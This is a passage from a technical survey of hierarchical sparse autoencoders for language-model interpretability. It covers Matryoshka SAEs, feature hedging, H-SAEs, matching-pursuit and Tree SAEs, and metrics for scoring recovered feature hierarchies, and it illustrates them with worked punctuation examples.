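A general latent is useful if it by itself identifies a concept and if switching it off removes only that concept. Bussmann and colleagues tested this in three ways, each time using the full dictionary.

Each sparse probing task used a classifier trained on the single latent that best predicted the label. The 35 tasks covered professions, sentiment, programming and human languages, and news topics. The Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than the BatchTopK SAEs at every L0, and scored highest of all the SAE types over part of that range.

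The second test, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on deliberately biased data. For instance, every nurse in the data might be a woman, so the classifier confuses profession with gender. The researchers switched off the latents that represented gender and measured how accurately the classifier identified the profession afterward. If a latent for gender also contained part of "nurse", removing it would make the classifier worse at recognizing nurses.

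The third test, targeted probe perturbation, applies the same idea to several classes. The researchers switched off the latents most specific to one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. The Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six alternatives on both removal tests.

A punctuation latent would pass these tests if switching it off removed "punctuation mark" from commas as well as semicolons. An ordinary SAE with absorption would fail on commas because its punctuation latent is already off there. But none of the tasks involves punctuation, and few involve a parent concept and its children, so the scores measure how cleanly latents separate concepts in general.

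Explanations written by a language model predicted when latents fired about as well for Matryoshka latents as for BatchTopK latents. There was no clear gain on average over 1,000 latents, even though fewer exceptions might have made the general latents easier to explain.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a small dictionary generally doesn't learn clean general features, although the argument for nesting relies on it doing so. When an SAE has too few latents to give each correlated feature its own, it lowers its error by mixing part of one feature into the latent for another, which the paper calls feature hedging.

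Their simplest case has two features and one latent. Let $f_1$ be the parent and $f_2$ its child, with orthogonal directions of length one. The parent appears alone on a share $p_{10}$ of inputs and with the child on a share $p_{11}$. The latent uses the same direction, $\cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$, to detect and to reconstruct. At $\theta = 0$ it represents only the parent. Its expected squared error is

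$$E(\theta) = p_{10}\sin^2\theta + p_{11}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the damage that mixing does when the parent appears alone, and the second is what remains unreconstructed when both are present. For a small angle, the damage grows with the square of $\theta$, while the benefit grows in proportion to $\theta$ itself. A little mixing therefore always pays, however rare the child is. The best angle satisfies

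$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for a parent feature that appears alone with probability $p_{10} = 0.3$ and with its child with probability $p_{11} = 0.1$. The formula gives a latent with 30% as much of the child as of the parent. Its error is 0.070, compared with 0.100 for a latent that contains only the parent. When they swapped the two probabilities, so that the child usually appeared with the parent, this share rose to 85% in the best latent. They also trained a one-latent SAE on data with $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$. It learned about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, close to the formula's 24%.

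In the invented sample with 12,000 punctuation marks, 5,000 of them commas, a single latent for punctuation would contain 52% as much of $c$ as of $p$. It would fire on every mark but reconstruct a semicolon as $0.79p + 0.41c$, partly as a comma. Switching the latent off would therefore subtract some of $c$ along with $p$.

A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this mixing. A comma is always a punctuation mark, so adding some of $c$ to the encoder doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens. If the second feature sometimes appears without the first, mixing does make the latent fire on more tokens, and a strong enough penalty prevented it in the experiments. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty didn't help there either.

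Hedging adds $c$ to both the encoder and decoder directions of the punctuation latent, while absorption distorts only its encoder. Shrinking the dictionary makes hedging worse but reduces absorption.

Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in SAEs trained on language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing its training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should have lost those parts. They therefore measured how much of the change in the old latents' directions lay along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the result for 64 random directions. This hedging degree was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

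In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in links to style sheets and other kinds of file. This broader latent had apparently contained part of the direction for style sheet links, its most common special case.

These measurements come from ordinary SAEs, and the claim about Matryoshka SAEs is inferred from them. The smallest prefix works like a narrow SAE, so it should hedge like one. In the Gemma experiment it had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was strong. The small traces of other features in Bussmann and colleagues' toy experiment also fit this explanation. But the latents in a small prefix also contribute to the larger reconstructions, where the child feature has its own latent and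 mixing no longer helps. So they may hedge less than the latents of a separate SAE of the same size.

### Reweighting the losses

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two might cancel. Chanin and colleagues propose multiplying each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \left(\lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S_m\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

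Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. The loss is the usual Matryoshka loss if all the weights are 1, and the ordinary SAE loss if only the full dictionary has a weight above zero. The weighted version is called a balance Matryoshka SAE.

In a toy model, a parent feature appeared on 25% of inputs, and each of its three children appeared on 15% of those. The smallest prefix contained only the parent's latent. That latent showed hedging when the researchers trained it solely on its own prefix's loss, and absorption when they gave that loss no weight. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE represented all four features almost perfectly. The researchers started training from the correct solution, so the experiment shows only that training preserves it.

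The cancellation depends on how common each child is. A common child adds a lot to the small prefix's error, so the pressure to mix it into the parent latent is strong, but the same $\beta_m$ applies to every child. When the three children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight made hedging and absorption cancel for all of them. The best compromise, about 0.17, left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest. By analogy, a punctuation latent would still contain some of "comma" and miss some occurrences of a rare mark. The researchers suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave that to later work.

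They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using five prefixes, the smallest with 128 latents. Each prefix had a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight, and they trained ten SAEs for each fraction. At a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest prefix 32% of the full dictionary's weight, the SAEs beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on feature splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption remained low. The probing tasks included parts of speech such as prepositions and pronouns, which they chose because features this general should fall in the smallest prefixes.

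Scores on spurious correlation removal, however, improved as the small prefixes gained weight. The researchers say they don't fully understand why, since this test and targeted probe perturbation should measure the same thing. The advantage of the balanced version therefore depends partly on which test one trusts. That advantage is also only indirect evidence of hedging in Matryoshka SAEs, because the researchers compared benchmark scores and did not measure how much of each child the parent latents contained.

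Bussmann and colleagues had already tried two variants that bear on the same question. In one, they weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, which with their five standard sizes gives the smallest prefix a seventeenth of the full dictionary's weight. This did less damage to the language model's predictions, but absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse, perhaps because a seventeenth is too little. In the other, they stopped the larger prefixes from influencing the latents of the smaller ones, which also produced hedging in Chanin and colleagues' toy model. Absorption fell at low L0 values, but sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and the language model's predictions got worse, which hedging could explain.

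### What the order of the latents means

The loss favors early latents that reduce the reconstruction error. How much a latent reduces it depends on both how often the latent fires and how much it contributes when it does. The loss has no term for generality, so the nesting itself isn't necessarily a hierarchy with general features in the first prefix and their children in later ones.

Early latents are active much more often than later ones. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 of the 32 latents active on a token came from the first 2,304. About three came from the last 18,432, which make up half the dictionary. General features are usually common, so they tend to come early, but not always.

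A child feature with large activations can come before its parent in the order of latents. Suppose that punctuation marks make up 12% of tokens and commas 5%, but the model represents a comma as $p + 3c$. The parent direction $p$ then contributes $0.12 \times 1^2 = 0.12$ to the average squared length of the activations, and the comma direction $c$ contributes $0.05 \times 3^2 = 0.45$. If the smallest prefix has one latent, its best direction contains about 2.6 times as much of $c$ as of $p$, so the first latent would be closer to "comma" than to "punctuation mark".

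The order of the groups also does not identify any latent's parent. The parent of a comma latent in the third group could be in the first group, in the third group or missing from the dictionary. The first group might also contain a latent for digits, which is unrelated to commas. The grouping ranks every latent in an earlier group above every latent in a later one, whereas a hierarchy of features leaves most pairs unranked.

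Researchers still need a measure such as activation coverage to find parent-child pairs. Nesting makes that measure more useful, because coverage can identify a parent latent that keeps firing on its child's tokens, but unrelated latents can still be mistaken for parents.

### Nested training in Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind adopted nested training for a large public release in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have about 16,000 to a million latents. The release also includes transcoders, similar networks trained to reproduce what part of a layer computes.

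Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team used "a version of Matryoshka loss" because others had documented that it helps reduce absorption. The product page, *Gemma Scope*, claims more broadly that this training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws. The technical paper reports no absorption figures for the new SAEs to support either statement, and it lists whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting among the open problems the release might help solve. The release therefore shows that nested training is practical at this scale and that one major laboratory considered it worthwhile, but it adds no independent evidence that nesting keeps general latents intact.

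McDougall and colleagues report that in SAEs for the one-billion-parameter model, early latents fire considerably more often than later ones, though the latents are not strictly in order of frequency. One would expect this pattern if the order reflects each latent's total contribution to the reconstruction.

The team also penalized latents that fire often during training, which may work against very general latents. With a strong penalty, no latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. In the invented sample, 12% of tokens are punctuation marks, so an SAE with that limit could not have a latent that fires on all of them, regardless of the nested loss.

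## Autoencoders with a built-in tree or stepwise coding

A Matryoshka SAE can keep its punctuation latent firing on commas, but the trained network doesn't record that the comma latent belongs under the punctuation latent. The H-SAE and the Tree SAE record such links by giving each specific latent one parent, and the latent can't fire unless its parent does. The matching pursuit SAE has no links, but it picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the activation before picking the next.

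Researchers were imposing trees on sparse representations before SAEs existed. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites work by Jenatton and colleagues on sparse coding, the signal-processing method that SAEs build on. They used a penalty to impose a hierarchy on which components could be active together.

### A small dictionary under each latent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, designed the H-SAE around the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed. (Park is an author of both papers.) In that geometry, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a refinement, and the refinements of one parent lie in a small subspace. The H-SAE encodes an activation as follows:

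1. A TopK SAE, the top level, keeps its 32 largest latents.
2. For each of these, a matrix projects the activation into a subspace of four or eight dimensions that belongs to that latent.
3. A small SAE with 16 or 64 sublatents encodes the projected vector and keeps only the largest sublatent.
4. A second matrix maps the result back to the full space, where it is added to the parent's own contribution.

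The reconstruction is therefore

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K(x)} \big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, S_j(V_j\, x) \big),$$

where $K(x)$ is the set of active top-level latents, $z_j$ and $d_j$ are the value and decoder direction of latent $j$, $V_j$ and $U_j$ are the two matrices, and $S_j$ is the small SAE.

In the three-dimensional example, a comma has the activation $2p + c$. The punctuation latent takes the value 2 and activates its sub-dictionary, which operates in the plane of $c$ and $q$. The comma sublatent is 1 and the question mark sublatent is 0, so the H-SAE keeps the comma sublatent and adds $c$. On a semicolon, both sublatents are 0, and the punctuation latent reconstructs the activation alone.

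The design assumes that a child has one parent and that siblings exclude each other. The second assumption holds for commas and question marks, since no token is both, but not for the special cases of "comma", because a single comma can both follow a name and precede a quotation. A word with three parents, such as "Lily", would need a separate sublatent under each.

Keeping exactly one sublatent also means that one is selected even when none is relevant. In an H-SAE that Muchane and colleagues trained on Gemma's vocabulary vectors, the word "Queen" activated a top-level latent for "king" at 0.53, but the selected sublatent, for crowns, had a value of about −0.001. Counting how often a sublatent is selected would therefore greatly overstate how often it represents something.

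The loss adds a tenth of the top level's own reconstruction error to the error of the whole H-SAE. Without this term, top-level latents could do nothing more than switch on their sub-dictionaries. The term works like training a Matryoshka SAE with two prefixes, where the smaller prefix has a tenth of the larger one's weight.

A further penalty pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. This can't prevent absorption, because in the absorbed solution described earlier, the punctuation latent's encoder, $p - c$, is already orthogonal to the comma latent's decoder, $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. The researchers saw no clear loss of interpretability without the penalty, but kept it because it reduces the number of latents that never fire.

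The gate doesn't rule out absorption either. A comma sublatent can fire only when its parent does, but the top level is still a TopK SAE with thousands of latents. If one of these represents the whole comma, its decoder direction can include the punctuation direction, and the punctuation latent may then not fire on commas.

### What the H-SAE achieved

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations much better than TopK SAEs with the same number of top-level latents. One H-SAE did as well as a TopK SAE that takes four times as much computation.

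The H-SAE saves computation by running only the sub-dictionaries whose parent latents are active. With about 16,000 top-level latents, each with 16 sublatents and a four-dimensional subspace, the dictionary gains roughly 260,000 sublatents, but the extra projections add less than 2% to the top level's computation. However, the accuracy comparison gives the H-SAE an advantage, because it can use 32 latents and 32 sublatents on each token, while the TopK SAE can use only 32 latents.

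In the test on first letters, the H-SAEs had less absorption, and it rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. The researchers also tested for duplicate latents. An ordinary SAE may have one latent for a full stop in English and another for one in French, although the language model shares many features across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. English passages and their French translations shared on average 3.1 of the eight latents in the TopK SAE and 3.8 in the H-SAE. The overlap was also higher in the H-SAE for the other five language pairs, by similarly modest amounts.

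The evidence that the sub-dictionaries contain *children* consists of examples. One top-level latent responds to marriage in several languages and has sublatents for divorce, engagement and marriage. Another responds to question words, with sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who". A third responds to the San Francisco Bay Area and has a sublatent for Stanford.

Some sublatents are kinds of their parent concept, as "who" is a kind of question word. Others are related to the parent in a different way, such as divorce under marriage, or Stanford under the Bay Area, where it is located. The training objective rewards any detail that improves the reconstruction when the parent is active, whether or not it makes the concept more specific. Muchane and colleagues didn't measure how many sublatents are kinds of their parent.

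The choice of coordinates may matter as much as the architecture. On the vocabulary vectors, the H-SAE learned latents with coherent meanings only after the researchers whitened the space, as Park and colleagues had done. The main experiments measure error by Euclidean distance at an internal layer, where nobody has established the right coordinates.

### Coding a comma in steps

The matching pursuit SAE, or MP-SAE, has a flat dictionary and an unusual encoder. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, adapted it from matching pursuit, a 1993 algorithm for decomposing signals. The encoder keeps track of the residual $r$, the part of the activation it hasn't yet explained. At each step it does three things:

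1. It computes the dot product of $r$ with every decoder direction and picks the latent with the largest.
2. It adds that dot product to the latent's value.
3. It subtracts the latent's contribution from $r$.

With latents for $p$, $c$ and $q$, the comma takes two steps:

| Step | Residual before | Dot products with $p$, $c$, $q$ | Latent picked | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | Punctuation, value 2 | (0, 1, 0) |
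| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 | Comma, value 1 | (0, 0, 0) |

The encoder codes a semicolon in one step. The child is what remains after the encoder subtracts the parent. This remainder is the refinement in Park and colleagues' account.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the latent just picked. If $d$ is that latent's direction, of length one, then

$$d \cdot \big(r - (d \cdot r)\, d\big) = d \cdot r - d \cdot r = 0.$$

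The residual is guaranteed to be orthogonal only to the latest latent picked, though Costa and colleagues found that it was often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones too. The next latent can still overlap with those already picked. For example, if the dictionary had no latent for $c$ but had one at 60 degrees to $p$, in the plane of $p$ and $c$, the encoder would pick $p$ first and that latent second.

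Costa and colleagues call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if latents at different levels of a hierarchy have orthogonal directions, while latents at the same level may overlap. The refinements for "comma" and "full stop" may point in similar directions, but both must be at right angles to "punctuation mark". They present this as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' result, but it is stronger. Park and colleagues derived right angles between a parent and the refinements below it. The new definition also requires a right angle between "punctuation mark" and the step from "dog" to "corgi", because they are at different levels.

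The encoder picks latents from strong to weak, so their order doesn't reveal which latent is the parent. If the model represents a comma as $p + 3c$, the encoder picks the comma latent before the punctuation latent. The latent picked after the punctuation latent might also be unrelated to it, such as a latent for English text. A researcher still has to find the parent-child pairs afterwards.

### Recovery on synthetic data

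Costa and colleagues tested the MP-SAE on artificial data adapted from Bussmann and colleagues' tree. The data had eleven parent features, three of which had three children each. Each of these three parents appeared on 20% of inputs, and one of its children appeared with it 60% of the time. The strengths of parent and child varied independently around 1.5. The researchers also varied the similarity between the directions of features at the same level.

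When those directions were orthogonal, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided absorption, but they gave siblings negatively correlated directions, and two of the four runs shown failed. The MP-SAE recovered every direction and value, and did so again at a correlation of 0.3 and partly at 0.6. At 0.9 all the designs did worse, and the MP-SAE kept parents and children apart but captured less of the similarity between siblings.

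This setting is favourable for stepwise coding because the space had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so there was no superposition. In a language model, an activation has small components along the directions of many features that aren't present. The method could pick one of these by mistake, and an early wrong pick changes every later step. The researchers warn that the method may be brittle under heavy noise.

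Most of their other experiments used image models, with only preliminary tests on a language model. On four image models, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Its error also never rose when it took more steps than usual, so a user can choose the number of steps after training. A TopK SAE can become less accurate when it uses a different number of latents than in training.

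### Why the results for matching pursuit conflict

Cao and colleagues trained MP-SAEs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small and found significantly more absorption and splitting than in plain TopK SAEs. The MP-SAE latents were also more similar to one another and harder to explain, although MP-SAEs produced the most accurate reconstructions of all the designs tested.

One likely reason is the rule for when to stop. Suppose that a comma inside a quotation has the activation $2p + c + e$, where $e$ is orthogonal to the others and represents "inside a quotation", and that the encoder may take only two steps:

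| Dictionary includes | First pick | Second pick | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$, $c$, $e$ | $p$ | $c$ or $e$ | 1 |
| $p$, $e$ and the whole comma, $(2p + c)/\sqrt{5}$ | Whole comma | $e$ | 0 |

When the number of steps is limited, using one latent for the whole comma, instead of separate latents for "punctuation mark" and "comma", frees a step for something else. The same incentive causes absorption in a TopK SAE. Cao and colleagues set a maximum number of active latents per token. On the synthetic data, Costa and colleagues let the encoder continue until the residual was almost zero or the set of active latents stopped changing. A combined latent would have saved few steps there because the strengths of parent and child varied independently, so it would usually have left a remainder that took further steps to remove.

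The greedy choice adds to the problem because the unit vector that has the largest dot product with an activation is the one pointing in the same direction. Once the dictionary has a latent for the whole comma, $2p + c$, the encoder selects it over the punctuation latent on an ordinary comma, since its dot product with the activation is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the punctuation latent's is 2. This leaves no residual for the punctuation latent to reconstruct.

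A measurement by Costa and colleagues fits this explanation. The directions in an MP-SAE's dictionary overlapped more than those in ordinary SAEs, but the directions of latents that fired together overlapped less. They interpret this as conditional orthogonality. However, a dictionary with one latent for $p$ and others for whole commas and whole question marks would show the same pattern, since the comma and question mark latents overlap heavily and would rarely fire together.

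No one has tested this explanation by training MP-SAEs on the synthetic tree with a tight limit on steps. For now, the two results are compatible. Stepwise coding can recover a hierarchy when features don't interfere and the limit on steps is loose, but the GPT-2 findings are more relevant to language models. The team that reported them had designed a competing SAE, but it used measures that others had devised.

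### A tree that changes during training

Cao and colleagues divide the latents of their Tree SAE into two or four layers. (These are layers of the dictionary, not of the language model.) Each latent has one parent in an earlier layer, or else belongs to an imaginary root that is always active. If $a(i)$ is the parent of latent $i$, its final value is

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } a(i) \text{ is the root or } f_{a(i)}^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

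If the punctuation latent is off, a comma latent beneath it is also off, and so is every latent beneath that one. Several siblings can fire at once and the tree can have more than two levels, unlike in an H-SAE.

The Tree SAE's loss sums the reconstruction errors from using the first layer alone, the first two layers, and so on. This is the Matryoshka loss with a boundary after each layer, so the Tree SAE's additions are the gate and the assigned parents.

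Cao and colleagues argue that this combination makes both latents contribute to the child's concept, as their reconstruction condition requires. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosine similarities of the parent's and child's decoder directions with the direction of the child's concept. If the two decoder directions are nearly orthogonal, the losses on an input that contains the child's concept at strength 1 are approximately

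$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} = 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{tree}} = 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2.$$

| Who reconstructs the child's concept | $S_p$ | $S_c$ | Ordinary loss | Tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tree loss penalizes a parent that contributes nothing, but it is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept by itself, a possibility stated in the proof. Only the parent's other cases, such as semicolons and question marks, keep the punctuation latent from becoming a comma latent. The same incentive causes feature hedging in Matryoshka SAEs, and the gate doesn't remove it.

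**Moving children to new parents.** A latent under a parent that rarely fires receives little training. Every few thousand training steps, the program therefore calculates how many children each parent should have. For each parent, it adds up the training loss on the inputs where that parent fires. This total is high if the parent fires often or leaves a lot unexplained. The program then assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most loss per child.

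Suppose a punctuation latent has a total of 12, a digit latent has a total of 5, and there are four children to allocate. The first two go to punctuation, since 12 and 12/2 = 6 are both more than 5. The third goes to digits, because 5 is more than 12/3 = 4. The fourth goes to punctuation, because 4 is more than 5/2 = 2.5.

To get closer to these numbers, the program moves only dead latents, which are those that have not fired for 10 million tokens. Halfway through training, it attaches the remaining dead latents to the root so they can fire freely.

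The rule moves spare latents to where the error is large, regardless of meaning, and a latent that fires keeps its parent whatever it comes to represent. A comma latent could therefore end up under a latent for English text, where it could fire on every comma in an English corpus.

### Tests of the Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues compared Tree SAEs with TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, all with 24,576 latents, at L0 values of about 32 to 80. The Tree SAEs had about as much absorption and splitting as the Matryoshka SAEs and much less than the TopK SAEs. They composed features slightly more often than the Matryoshka SAEs but reconstructed the activations more accurately than both the Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. With 6,144 latents, the Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than the Matryoshka SAEs, but this advantage mostly disappeared with 49,152.

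The researchers also devised a hierarchy score. They sampled 100 parent features from the half of the dictionary that fires more often, found candidate children for each, and calculated the share of parent-child pairs that passed their test for the reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs scored far higher than the other designs.

Part of this lead may come from the test itself. The Tree SAE's training favours the property that the score measures. For the other SAEs, the researchers had to search for children by masked cosine similarity, using the version of that measure that worked best on Tree SAEs. But the same search found more valid pairs in Tree SAEs than in the others, and the assigned parents did only slightly better than the search. The advantage therefore comes mainly from the latents that training produces, not from having a list of their parents.

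Cao and colleagues report that sibling latents fired together less than 3% of the time, and take this as a sign that children cover different cases. But in a two-layer Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, only six of the 18,432 second-layer latents can fire on a token, so most pairs would seldom fire together anyway.

The researchers acknowledge that some assigned pairs still fail the reconstruction condition and that Tree SAEs have more dead latents than other SAEs. In one experiment, moving children reduced dead latents to almost zero, compared with 8% in one layer without it. That experiment used an auxiliary loss on every layer to revive dead latents, while the main experiments used it only on the first, which improved reconstruction but left more dead latents. The researchers suggest replacing the all-or-nothing gate with a softer one.

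In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of SAEs together with parent-child links between latents in different dictionaries, rather than within one. This produces a collection of separate trees, called a forest. Tracing latents through SAEs of increasing width also links dictionaries, but only after each SAE has been trained separately. Training the links with the SAEs lets the links influence what the latents become, so the links are no longer an independent finding about the latents.

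### What a gated pair shows about the model

In an H-SAE or a Tree SAE, a parent fires on 100% of its child's tokens because the program sets the child to zero wherever the parent doesn't fire. Perfect coverage is therefore not evidence that the language model has a hierarchy.

The gate can even pair two unrelated features as parent and child. Suppose a model represents "comma" and "Tuesday" along orthogonal directions, and an SAE has placed its Tuesday latent under its comma latent. If the comma latent takes the value 0.01 on "Tuesday", the gate opens, because it only requires a value above zero. The Tuesday latent can then activate, and the comma latent's 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared error. Training would favour this faint activation wherever the sparsity rule allows it. The Tree SAE's time latent is weakly active on political words, which fits this pattern.

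A gate can be useful even if it isn't evidence of a relation between the features. If it makes the punctuation latent fire on commas, that latent detects punctuation more reliably.

The constraint's effect on reconstruction is better evidence about the model than the firing pattern is. If activations had no hierarchical structure, preventing latents from firing without a parent should make reconstruction worse. The Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than TopK SAEs at the same L0, so the tree evidently isn't a bad fit. But the gate doesn't apply to the first layer, which contains most of the active latents (21 of 32 in a four-layer SAE with an L0 of 32). A stricter control would train the same SAE with fixed, randomly assigned parents. If it reconstructed activations nearly as well, the good fit would depend little on the particular tree.

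Labels withheld from training provide another check. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) applied a two-level SAE modelled on the H-SAE to image classifiers that had learned only broad, labelled concepts. On artificial pictures of kitchens, the SAE found ingredients such as "apple" and, beneath them, variants such as "red apple". A classifier trained on these discoveries then predicted the withheld labels with an average score of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages leave out every discovery that didn't match a withheld label well enough, so they don't show how many of the SAE's links were spurious.

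The corresponding check for punctuation would be to train a "punctuation mark" probe on semicolons, full stops and question marks, and test whether it also identifies commas. If it does, the model's activations contain something that commas share with the other marks, independently of any gate, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

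## Tests of whether a recovered hierarchy is sound

A latent that fires on every comma may be a parent of the comma latent, or it may fire on nearly everything. Even a real parent is unreliable if its value drops as the comma latent's value rises. Most teams that proposed a hierarchical SAE chose their own examples and measures, which makes the designs hard to compare. Grandien and colleagues therefore listed the requirements that any hierarchy of latents should meet and scored six types of SAE against them. Other researchers start from a hierarchy they already know, because they generated the data or because a dictionary such as WordNet provides it.

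### Seven requirements

The requirements are:

1. A person can understand what each latent represents.
2. The parent is more general than the child.
3. Children of the same parent resemble one another.
4. The parent fires whenever the child does (activation implication).
5. When both fire, the parent's value is at least as high as the child's (activation dominance).
6. When the parent fires, at least one of its children usually fires too (frequent refinement).
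7. The parent's value rises and falls with that of its strongest child (conditional correlation).

Grandien and colleagues measure a latent's generality without labels by calculating how similar the inputs that activate it are to one another. Pictures of tennis rackets resemble each other more than pictures of tennis in general do, so a parent should have a lower score than its child. They checked this on the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where the parent had the lower score in 94% of the links. However, a latent that fires on unrelated pictures also gets a low score, so the measure can't distinguish an abstract latent from an incoherent one.

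The last four requirements concern only the latents' values. Let $a_p(x)$ and $a_c(x)$ be the values of the parent and the child on input $x$, and $C(p)$ the set of the parent's children. The first three scores are shares of inputs:

$$\text{implication} = P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$$

$$\text{dominance} = P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0 \text{ and } a_c > 0)$$

$$\text{refinement frequency} = P\big(\max_{c \in C(p)} a_c > 0 \mid a_p > 0\big)$$

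Implication is the same quantity as activation coverage. The fourth score is a rank correlation over the inputs on which at least one child fires:

$$\text{conditional correlation} = \rho_s\big(a_p,\ \max_{c \in C(p)} a_c\big)$$

It is 1 if the parent's value always rises with the strongest child's, and −1 if it always falls.

### A punctuation family, scored

Suppose a punctuation latent has two children, one for commas and one for question marks, and the three latents have these values on eight tokens:

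| Token | Punctuation latent | Comma latent | Question mark latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Comma 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Comma 3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Comma 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Question mark 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Question mark 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Full stop | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Semicolon | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The punctuation latent fires on three of the four commas, so implication is 0.75 for the comma latent. On two of those three commas, the punctuation latent's value is at least as high as the comma latent's, so dominance is 0.67. Both scores are 1 for the question mark latent. The punctuation latent fires on seven tokens, and a child fires with it on five of them, so refinement frequency is 0.71. The family has no child for full stops or semicolons, which is why Grandien and colleagues don't expect this score to reach 1.

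The conditional correlation is −0.94. Comma 4 contributes to this because the punctuation latent doesn't fire there, which is ordinary absorption. Without that comma, implication rises to 1, but the correlation is still −0.90. The punctuation latent fires on every remaining comma, but more weakly when the comma latent fires more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. It matters to anyone who uses the latent's value to measure how strongly the model represents punctuation, and activation coverage can't detect it.

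The correlation can also be negative because the score pools all the children. Suppose the punctuation latent is always 1 on commas and 2 on question marks, while the comma latent is always 3 on commas and the question mark latent is always 1 on question marks. The correlation is then −1, although the parent's value doesn't change with the child's strength in either group. Calculating the correlation for each child separately would avoid this.

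A faithful SAE can also score badly. If the strengths of parent and child vary independently in the model, as in Costa and colleagues' synthetic tree, an SAE that recovers both exactly will have a correlation of about zero. If the model represents a comma as $p + 3c$, such an SAE will have a dominance of zero. Both scores rely on the assumption that strength measures evidence for a concept, which may not be true of every model.

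### Six designs on image data

Grandien and colleagues compared a TopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, another with nested sparsity levels, a matching pursuit SAE, an H-SAE and an EWG-SAE, which divides its latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. They trained each type on activations from three models, using three random seeds per model. The SAEs had about 6,144 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time during evaluation.

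All of the data were images, so the results provide no direct evidence about commas. CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained only on images, give one activation per image. Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that also accepts images. The researchers gave it no text prompt and took its activations at positions representing patches of an image.

They built the graphs by activation coverage, on different images from those they used for scoring. H-SAEs didn't need this step, because they come with their own links. For CLIP, the graphs had these sizes, averaged over the three seeds:

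| SAE type | Latents in the graph | Greatest depth | Latents at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.67 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.67 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | none | none |

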